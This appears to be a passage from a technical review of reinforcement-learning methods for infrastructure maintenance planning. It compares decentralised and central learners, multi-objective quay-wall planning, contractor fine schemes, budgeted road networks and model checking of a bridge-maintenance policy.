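The percentages also rise because a redundant system is cheaper to maintain. In units of cost, the average loss was largest with two components needed, at 7.8, compared with 2.0 with four, 6.6 with three and 5.2 with one.

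The averages use only the best of ten runs, so they understate the cost an owner should expect from a single run. The next table shows the extra cost of individual runs when one component is enough.

| | Best run | Median run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Q-learning | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| DCMAC: separate choices, full information | 6.8% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| IACC: local agents, central critic | 6.3% | 10.1% | 16.3% |
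| MAPPO | 7.4% | 12.6% | 30.3% |
| Independent PPO | 8.6% | 10.9% | 24.1% |
| QMIX | 12.5% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| VDN | 15.4% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| Independent actor-critic | 14.9% | 30.8% | 341% |

For the seven methods in which agents choose separately, the median run cost about 16% more than the central plan, averaged across the methods. The tuned rule cost 39% more than the plan, and every run was cheaper than the rule except two failed runs of the independent actor-critic method.

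The true loss may be larger, because the planning program reached its 48-hour limit before finishing. It had shown only that no plan could cost less than about 43.7. If a plan at that cost existed, the average loss with one component needed would be 27%. The gap between the best plan the program found and the minimum it proved also shows why nobody has measured the loss from decentralisation for a system with 100 components.

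Bhustali and colleagues repeated the experiment with two and three components, without the charge for starting work, and with a lower penalty for failure. The loss again grew with redundancy. They also checked three of the methods against another team's software and found the same trend.

### What the agents got wrong

When the system needs only one working component, the central plan maintains components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and lets the other two fail. Most of the separate agents also learned to let components 3 and 4 fail, but they coordinated the repairs of components 1 and 2 less well.

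The best local team made no inspections. Agents 1 and 2 each repaired their component every five periods, with agent 2 starting three periods earlier, so the repairs never coincided. Neither agent received the time as an input, but without inspections a component's damage estimate follows the same course after every repair, so each agent could use its estimate to keep track of time.

In its best run, DCMAC maintained only component 2. Every agent had access to all the damage estimates, so missing information cannot explain the worse result. Even one of the central learners sometimes settled on this plan, which costs about 7% more than the near-optimal one. An agent has little to gain by deviating from it alone.

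The type of expense behind the losses varied by method. Some teams repaired too often, others inspected at the wrong times, and others accepted too much risk.

### Why a spare component is hard to manage

An invented game with two components shows how redundancy can mislead agents. Repairing a component costs 1 and guarantees that it works. An unrepaired component fails half the time, and a system failure costs 10.

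| Expected reward | Both repair | One repairs | Neither repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components needed | −2 | −6 | −7.5 |
| One component enough | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |

If both components are needed and only one agent repairs, the other component still causes a failure half the time, so the expected reward is −1 − 5 = −6. If one component is enough, a single repair always prevents failure, and a second repair only lowers the reward by 1. With no repairs, both components fail together a quarter of the time, so the expected reward is −2.5.

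When both repairs are needed, each agent should repair regardless of what the other does, but when one is enough, each should repair only if the other does not. VDN cannot represent this dependence on the other agent's action because it adds up one value per agent, so a repair contributes the same value whether the other agent repairs or waits.

Suppose VDN learns from all four combinations of actions equally often and one component is enough. If the other agent waits, a repair improves the reward by 1.5, from −2.5 to −1. If the other agent repairs, it worsens the reward by 1, from −1 to −2. The average effect is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = +0.25, so the best additive fit values a repair 0.25 higher than waiting:

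| One component enough | Both repair | One repairs | Neither repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Best additive fit | −1.375 | −1.625 | −1.875 |

According to the fit, two repairs are best, so both agents repair and the team pays twice as much as necessary. More training on the same mix of actions would not correct the error.

But the mix of actions changes as the agents learn. If one agent repairs more than 60% of the time, the average effect of a repair by the other becomes negative, so the other learns to wait. The team can then find the right division of work if one agent happens to start repairing more often. This dependence on chance may be one reason training runs differ so much.

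QMIX is more flexible but has a related problem. It cannot represent an agent that prefers to repair when the other waits and to wait when the other repairs, yet a good agent in the invented game should have both preferences. If all four combinations of actions count equally, the closest fit QMIX allows gives the same value, −1.33, to every combination with at least one repair. The agents then learn to avoid having no repairs, but not that a second repair is wasteful.

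Bhustali and colleagues analyse a similar game in which both components have already failed. The team pays c₁ or c₂ for each repair, and a much larger penalty F if the system stays broken. They prove that the best additive fit values agent 1's repair higher than waiting by

F/2 − c₁

This result is the same whether the system needs both components or only one. With repairs costing 1 and a penalty of 10, the difference is 4, so both agents repair under VDN. That is correct if both components are needed, but if one is enough, only the agent with the cheaper repair should act.

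They also conclude that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action in the redundant system, but their proof shows only that it cannot value all four combinations of actions correctly. This makes the right choice harder to learn but not impossible. QMIX could still assign one agent to repair and the other to wait, as long as it misjudged some of the other combinations. In the four-component experiment, QMIX and VDN matched the cost of the central plan when all components were needed, but were among the worst methods when one was enough.

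Methods that do not split up a team value can also get stuck. Bhustali and colleagues demonstrate this with the Climb Game, an older test in which two agents choose among three actions and receive a shared reward:

| | A chooses 1 | A chooses 2 | A chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B chooses 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward, 11, requires both agents to choose action 1. But while B is still choosing at random, action 1 earns A an average of −6.3, action 2 earns −7.7 and action 3 earns 3.7, so A learns to choose 3. B then does best by choosing 2, for a reward of 6, and A does best by switching to 2 as well, which raises the reward to 7. If only one of them then switches to action 1, the reward falls to −30.

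The two central learners always found the 11, because they treat each pair of actions as a single choice. DCMAC always ended at 7, and the local agents with a central critic usually did. VDN never did better than 6. A maintenance team faces a milder version of this problem when a better plan requires several agents to change their repair schedules together.

### What local control offers in return

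Owners may still prefer separate agents because a failure of the central controller can bring down the whole system. Ding and Pournaras add that an attacker who takes over the controller could also bring it down. With local control, they argue, the agents next to a failed traffic signal can continue to respond to the traffic they detect. They can also keep learning, so they may adapt when the failure sends more traffic their way.

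The evidence for this argument is thin. Ding and Pournaras illustrate it with traffic signals and cite earlier work, but they don't report an experiment in which a controller fails. They acknowledge that broken communication could leave agents with outdated information and slow the recovery. They recommend that agents switch to cautious behaviour when communication becomes unreliable, and that researchers test teams with failed controllers, lost messages and attacks. Neither maintenance benchmark includes such tests.

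Their argument about failures supports local action more clearly than local training. Agents trained with a CTDE method also act on local information, so they could continue if the central computer broke down after training. Local training matters more if several owners refuse to pool their data, or if agents have to keep learning during a disruption.

With the right method, agents in the four-component system did almost as well without central training. When one component was enough, the best run of independent PPO lost 8.6%, compared with 7.4% for MAPPO, its counterpart with a central critic. But the supposedly independent agents shared one neural network, so training them would still require cooperation between the owners. Independent Q-learning also failed with 100 agents, so the gap might not stay this small in a large system.

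Some evidence from outside infrastructure favours central control. *Learning to crawl* (2025) compares central and distributed control of a simulated crawler with 12 suckers. As suckers failed, performance fell more slowly under central control. When the sucker at the head failed, fully distributed control lost 60% of its performance, while the most robust of the more centralised designs lost less than 20%. Only suckers failed in this test, not the central controller, so the result does not contradict the point about a single point of failure. It shows that a controller with an overview of the whole system can compensate better for broken parts, which is a large part of maintenance.

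Robustness also depends on the kind of disturbance. The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that a team can cope with disturbances to every agent's actions and still fail when a single agent receives faulty observations. Sharing one neural network among all agents, as both maintenance benchmarks do, sometimes made teams less robust.

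A central controller that broke down often enough would cost more than separate agents. With one component needed, the central plan costs 50.4, the separate agents cost 55.6 on average in their best runs, and the tuned rule costs 70.2. If staff follow the tuned rule whenever the central controller is down, and costs rise in proportion to its downtime, a rough calculation puts the central plan as cheaper than the separate agents unless the controller is down more than 26% of the time. If nobody maintained anything during a breakdown, the cost during that time might be closer to the 222 of the two failed training runs, and the limit would fall to about 3%.

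Even 3% is a generous allowance for yearly inspection decisions, because staff would usually have weeks to repair or replace a computer. The case for local control is stronger for traffic signals, which have to make their next decision within seconds. The main reason to use separate agents for a large structure is that nobody can calculate the central plan.

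## Maintenance goals that conflict: cost, collapse risk and traffic disruption

The maintenance agents described so far minimised a single total cost, which included the cost of failures. Many owners prefer to treat cost and safety as separate goals, because the plan that is cheapest on average may still carry an unacceptable risk of collapse. Contractors also want to work when it suits them, drivers want open roads, and all the roads in a network have to share one budget.

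### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose a city can spend at most €12 million on a wall. Plan A will certainly cost €10 million, while plan B is equally likely to cost €4 million or €16 million. Both plans cost €10 million on average, so both are within the limit if the city checks only the average cost. If it checks each possible cost instead, plan B exceeds the limit half the time.

The two orders have names in the research literature. With a utility function u and uncertain results R, they are:

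- scalarised expected return (SER): u(average of R)
- expected scalarised return (ESR): average of u(R)

If u is a weighted sum, both give the same answer. They can differ if u contains a threshold or a curve.

In *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization*, van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues (2024) chose ESR for maintaining Amsterdam's quay walls. They argue that under SER a structure might collapse in some cases as long as it was safe on average. This argument is stronger for safety than for money, because a city with hundreds of walls can offset high costs on one wall with low costs on another, but it can't offset a collapse by keeping other walls safe.

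ESR makes learning harder. An agent can normally ignore what it has already spent, since no decision can change it, but past costs matter when there is a spending limit. Suppose the city has spent €5 million, and the remaining work will cost €3 million or €11 million with equal chance. The average total is €12 million, just within the limit, but the actual total will be either €8 million or €16 million, so the plan has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

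The agent therefore has to track how much it has spent and estimate how likely each remaining cost is. MO-DCMAC, the method by van Remmerden and colleagues, gives the policy its running totals as inputs. Its critic learns a probability for every combination of remaining cost and collapse risk, instead of one average. With 11 possible values for each goal, there are 121 combinations. A third goal would raise this to 1,331, which is why the researchers tested only two. Their agent does not account for how long the street above the wall is closed.

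### Amsterdam's quay walls

In September 2020, a 150-year-old quay wall collapsed on the Grimburgwal in the centre of Amsterdam. Walls like this stand on wooden foundations that are hard to inspect because they are under water and beneath the street.

Their model of a wall section has 13 wooden parts: nine poles, three crossbeams and a floor. The poles stand in groups of three. One failed pole in a group adds 1% to the yearly risk of collapse, two add 10% and three add 40%. Repairing one of two failed poles in a group therefore lowers the risk about nine times as much as repairing the only failed pole in a group.

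MO-DCMAC extends DCMAC, one of the methods in the previous section's four-component experiment. One neural network receives the damage estimates for all parts and selects separately for each part whether to do nothing, repair or replace. It also determines each year whether to inspect the whole wall.

The plan covers 50 years, and yearly risks do not add up to the total risk. A risk of 1% a year gives a total of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, not 50%. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so the researchers use log(1 − yearly risk) as the safety reward. The program can then convert the sum of these logarithms back into the total risk.

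They tested two utility functions, with lower scores being better. A cost of 1 means replacing every part once.

The *threshold* score equals the cost if the total collapse risk is at most 10%. Between 10% and 20% it is 3 × (cost + 1), and above 20% it is 5 × (cost + 2). A plan that costs 1 therefore scores 1, 6 or 15, depending on its risk. Reducing the risk from 9% to 1% does not improve the score.

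The other utility follows *failure mode, effects and criticality analysis* (FMECA), a method the city's asset managers use. They grade each goal from 1 to 10, and the utility multiplies the grades. The researchers replaced the steps between grades with a smooth curve:

grade = 6 × log₁₀(1 + 10 × value / maximum)

The maximum is 4 for cost and 20% for collapse risk. Reaching either maximum adds 4 to that grade, and no grade can fall below 1. A plan with a cost of 1 and a risk of 2% gets a cost grade of 3.3 and a risk grade of 1.8, which are multiplied to give a score of 5.9. Halving the risk improves the score to 3.4, so making the plan safer still helps at this level of risk.

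The researchers also tested a simple structure with eight identical parts and a larger wall with 26. The table compares MO-DCMAC with the best of their tuned rules, which orders an inspection when enough parts seem to be in bad condition and then treats each part according to the inspection results.

| Structure and utility | Score, rule | Score, learned | Cost, rule | Cost, learned | Collapse risk, rule | Collapse risk, learned |
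|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 parts, FMECA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 8 parts, threshold | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 13 parts, FMECA | 5.6 | 5.1 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 13 parts, threshold | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.93 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 26 parts, FMECA | 10.8 | 7.3 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 26 parts, threshold | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 4.4% | 5.9% |

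The learned policy scored better in five of six cases. Its lead in the first row could be chance, because scores varied by more than 7 points between simulated runs. On the 13-part wall, it cut costs by 31% with the FMECA utility and 37% with the threshold, but carried a somewhat higher risk.

The fourth row also shows the effect of the order of averaging. The learned policy's average risk of 2.8% is far below the 10% limit, so under SER its score would equal its cost, 0.93. Its actual score is 1.13 because the risk exceeded the limit in some runs. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that this happened in 1.5% to 4% of the learned policy's runs, compared with less than 0.5% of the rule's. A city that found that share unacceptable would have to set a higher penalty.

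On the largest wall, training with the threshold utility did not settle on a stable policy. Van Remmerden and colleagues think this is partly because the utility rewards extra safety only when the risk crosses a limit, which gives an agent less guidance. They also suspect that the network's shared input layer could not handle so many parts.

The comparison includes no agent trained under SER and no ordinary single-goal learner, so it cannot show how much the order of averaging contributed to the results. *A Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Approach for Infrastructural Maintenance Planning* (van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method on a similar wall. That version led only narrowly, with an FMECA score of 13.7 against 14.7 for a simple rule that picks actions at random, with probabilities based on the damage estimates.

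A safety limit can also fail if the agent discounts the future. For the wall with a 1% yearly risk, a discount factor of 0.9 gives later years so little weight that the total risk appears to be 9.5%, just within the limit, when it is really 39%. In tests on the eight-part structure, lower discount factors led to policies with a higher risk of collapse, so the researchers used 0.995 with the threshold utility.

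### Contractors who share the blame for traffic jams

A quay wall has one owner, who can choose a utility function and train an agent on it, but on a motorway network several contractors may each plan their own work. *Collective Decision Making through Self-regulation* (Scharpff, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, extends the research on maintenance contractors described at the start. It uses planning algorithms and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good joint result. Its contractors do not learn by trial and error.

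The thesis considers contracts that specify the desired result and leave the timing to the contractors. Each contractor schedules its jobs for profit and pays fines that depend on the traffic disruption all the contractors cause together. In an invented example, contractors A and B each have to close one of two parallel roads for a week. Before fines, the work costs A €100,000 in week 1 or €130,000 in week 2, and it costs B €100,000 in week 1 or €110,000 in week 2.

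| | Contractors' costs | Cost of traffic delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in week 1 | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| A in week 1, B in week 2 | 210 | 20 | 230 |
| A in week 2, B in week 1 | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Both in week 2 | 240 | 80 | 320 |

Without fines, both contractors choose week 1. Suppose each is fined for the delay its own work adds. One closure alone causes delays worth 10, and two in the same week cause delays worth 80, so if both work in week 1, each pays 80 − 10 = 70. If they work in different weeks, each pays 10. Moving to week 2 while the other stays would cut B's total cost from 170 to 120 and A's from 170 to 140. Each contractor's fine depends on what the other does, so both have a reason to coordinate.

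The fines do not determine who should move. If the contractors take turns revising their plans, B moves if it goes first, for a total of 230, but if A goes first, A moves and B stays, for a total of 250. Scharpff found that contractors who take turns this way always settle on a joint plan eventually, but that the plan can be arbitrarily poor. The advantage is that they have to reveal only their planned work, not their costs.

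The authority could instead ask each contractor what moving to week 2 would cost, and move the one that reports the lower cost. If both answered honestly, A would report 30 and B would report 10, so B would move. But B could stay in week 1 by claiming 50.

A payment can remove this temptation. Suppose whoever keeps week 1 has to pay the amount the other contractor reported. If B claims 50, it saves its own 10 but pays 30, so it loses 20 by lying. If both are honest, A pays 10 and avoids a cost of 30. The authority has to keep the money, because if A's payment went to B, B could claim 29 and make a profit of 19.

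Applying this idea to a whole contract is much harder, since jobs can overrun and every delay changes the best plan. The thesis addresses this with payments like those in the earlier research, but they work only if the plans are optimal and contractors disclose exactly how they make decisions. Scharpff considers optimal plans hard to compute and the information too sensitive for most companies to share.

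One of the planning algorithms in the thesis, Conditional Return Policy Search, reduces computation by grouping sequences of decisions that lead to the same result. It found optimal plans for problems that researchers had considered impossible to solve. Another part of the thesis keeps profit and traffic disruption separate, so that officials can change their relative weight while the work is under way. This requires a coverage set, which contains a best plan for every weight. Computing the set exactly took too long for the maintenance problem, so Scharpff developed two ways to approximate it.

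Scharpff also tested the fines on people, in a game where players act as contractors and plan road maintenance. Over seven sessions, the fines clearly influenced decisions, but they sometimes led to unintended behaviour and harmful competition within the group. Players with stronger social relationships coordinated their work under the same fines. Seven sessions are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur, but they suggest that a payment rule may work well in a long-standing partnership and badly among strangers.

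### One budget for many roads and bridges

Even if contractors cooperate perfectly, the owner may not have enough money for every repair. Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution*, cite an estimate that half of Virginia's bridges have outlived their intended service life. Replacing the state's ageing bridges over the next 50 years would cost five times the expected funding.

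The study modelled a real network in Hampton Roads, Virginia, with nearly 100 road and bridge components. Each component has its own agent, which chooses among four levels of maintenance and three levels of inspection. The agents share one cost, which includes maintenance, inspection, the risk of failure and the time drivers lose because of the work. Unlike the quay wall study, it converts every goal except the constraints into money.

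The budget is a strict limit. Every agent is given the team's spending so far in the current budget period, and once the money is gone, the agents can choose only actions that cost nothing. Targets for the condition of roads and bridges have to hold only on average. For example, a policy would meet a 10% cap on bridges in poor condition if the share were 5% in half of the simulated futures and 15% in the other half. The program enforces these targets with an adjustable penalty, like the one that worked badly in the transmission grid. Saifullah and colleagues report that the agents nevertheless met the constraints and clearly outperformed standard rules and the policies currently in place.

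*Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) simulates a much larger case, a city with 68,800 road segments and a budget of $200 million a year for 20 years. Each segment is an agent, but all share the same neural networks, which also receive information about the average road condition and the remaining budget.

The agents learn how much long-term improvement each treatment produces per dollar. Every year, they propose a treatment for each segment, and a program ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the money runs out. This final step keeps the plan within budget whatever the agents propose.

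The following calculation uses the study's formula and prices for local streets, and ignores a year's wear. Road condition ranges from 0 to 10.

| Current condition | Treatment | Improvement | Cost per square metre | Improvement per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rehabilitation | 1.8 | $20 | 9.2 |
| 3 | Rehabilitation | 0.8 | $20 | 3.9 |
| 3 | Reconstruction | 7.0 | $150 | 4.7 |

A dollar spent on the better street buys about twice as much immediate improvement. A city that always repairs its worst roads first spends nearly everything on reconstruction while the other roads decline. The table below shows the average condition under four methods, all with the same budget:

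| | Average over 20 years | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worst roads first | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| Optimisation one year at a time | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Optimisation combined with a genetic algorithm | 5.50 | 5.68 |
| Learned plan | 5.62 | 5.86 |

Over the 20 years, the learned plan kept roads in 24% better condition than the worst-first rule, but only 2% better than the strongest alternative. It achieved these gains with the same budget, and the study does not calculate how much a city could save while keeping its roads in their current condition.

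The learned plan also did worse than both optimisation methods for the first four years. It spent heavily on rehabilitation for ten years and left most of the reconstruction until later. Officials who had to show results within four years might prefer one of the other plans. People on the worst streets might too, because the study sets no minimum condition for individual roads, so the average condition can improve while their own street stays in poor repair.

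On small networks, researchers can compare a learned plan with the best possible one. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) does this for ten sewer areas in Ontario. The owner decides which areas to flush with a five-year budget of $500,000, and must spend between $95,000 and $105,000 each year. About 2.25 million plans meet these limits.

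One part of the learned controller sets the year's budget, and another gives each area a priority. An optimisation program then selects the areas to flush. On a scale where 1 is pristine and 5 is failed, these were the results of 100 runs per method:

| | Average condition | Runs that found the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 1.4687 | – |
| Two-part learned controller | 1.4723 | 0 |
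| Deep Q-learning | 1.4744 | 9 |
| Optimisation with a genetic algorithm | 1.4716 | 11 |

The two-part controller never found the best plan, but in 86 runs it found the same close alternative, with a condition of 1.4691. That plan cost about $3,400 less than the best one. For an owner, the differences between these methods are negligible. The controller is split because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of areas. Fard and Yuan report that their method still found near-optimal plans with 15 and 20 areas.

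### Checking a trained policy

A policy that performs well on average can still fail in rare cases, and a few thousand simulated runs may not include those failures. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used *probabilistic model checking* to calculate the exact failure risk of a trained policy.

The policy manages three simulated bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition score from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent) and starts at 7, 8 or 9. Every four years, the owner receives 10 units of money to spend across all three bridges. Minor maintenance of one bridge costs 1 unit, major maintenance costs 2 and replacement costs 4.

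After training, the policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. The checking program starts with the possible initial conditions and looks up the policy's action for each. It then lists every situation that could follow, with its probability, and repeats this until it has found every situation that can occur under the policy. In this case, it found 27,856 situations, compared with 156,579 in the full model. It can then use the probabilities to calculate the chance that a bridge ever fails.

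Suppose a bridge is in poor condition with two years left. Under the policy's chosen action, it has a 2% chance of failing each year, a 28% chance of staying poor and a 70% chance of becoming good. A good bridge cannot fail within a year. The total risk of failure over the two years is then 2% + 28% × 2%, or 2.56%.

Under the policy for three bridges, the chance that at least one would fail within 20 years was 3.55%. The same kind of calculation over all possible policies gave a minimum of 0%. The gap does not seem to be mainly due to a lack of money, because the policy had only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever using up its budget.

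These numbers are exact only for the assumed deterioration. If the yearly chance of failure in the two-year example were 4% instead of 2%, and the chance of staying poor 26%, the same policy would have a total risk of 5.04%. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates and took others from published values for bridge cables. The model also assumes that an untreated bridge drops by at most one level a year, which leaves time to intervene and helps explain why a careful policy could avoid failure completely. Real bridges can collapse without warning, as Gross notes the Carola Bridge in Dresden did in 2024. Inspectors can also rate the same bridge several points apart, whereas the simulated policy is always given the true condition.

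The check also revealed a flaw in the learned policy. When Gross changed its inputs to always indicate the last four years of the plan, the failure risk rose to 7.5%. The reward gives the agent less reason to prevent failures near the end of the plan. The agent receives up to 1 point for each year without a failure, minus a share for maintenance costs, so a failure in year 5 loses it about 15 years of reward, but a failure in the final year loses it at most one. Near the end, it gains by spending less on maintenance, which leaves the bridges in worse condition for whoever manages them next. A penalty based on the bridges' final condition could reduce this incentive, and the method by Saifullah and colleagues allows for one.

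Gross also measured how strongly the policy's output reacts to small changes in each input. Overall, it reacted most to the year and to the position in the four-year budget cycle. Of the three bridges, it reacted most to the condition of bridge 1, even when only bridge 2 was in poor condition. When only bridge 3 was in poor condition, that bridge's condition had the sixth-largest effect of the policy's seven inputs. The policy may still have maintained bridge 3 by routine rather than in response to its condition, since its most common choice was minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3.

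The bias towards bridge 1 also affected safety less than it might seem. When the policy received a rating of bridge 1 with three levels instead of ten, the failure risk stayed at about 3.5%. Gross suggests retraining with a penalty based on the worst bridge, or with a network that treats all bridges alike, and then checking the new policy.

Calculating the failure risk took less than a minute, so an owner could repeat it with several deterioration rates before using a policy. But each additional bridge multiplies the number of possible combinations of conditions by ten, so an owner would have to simplify a network the size of Hampton Roads before checking it this way.
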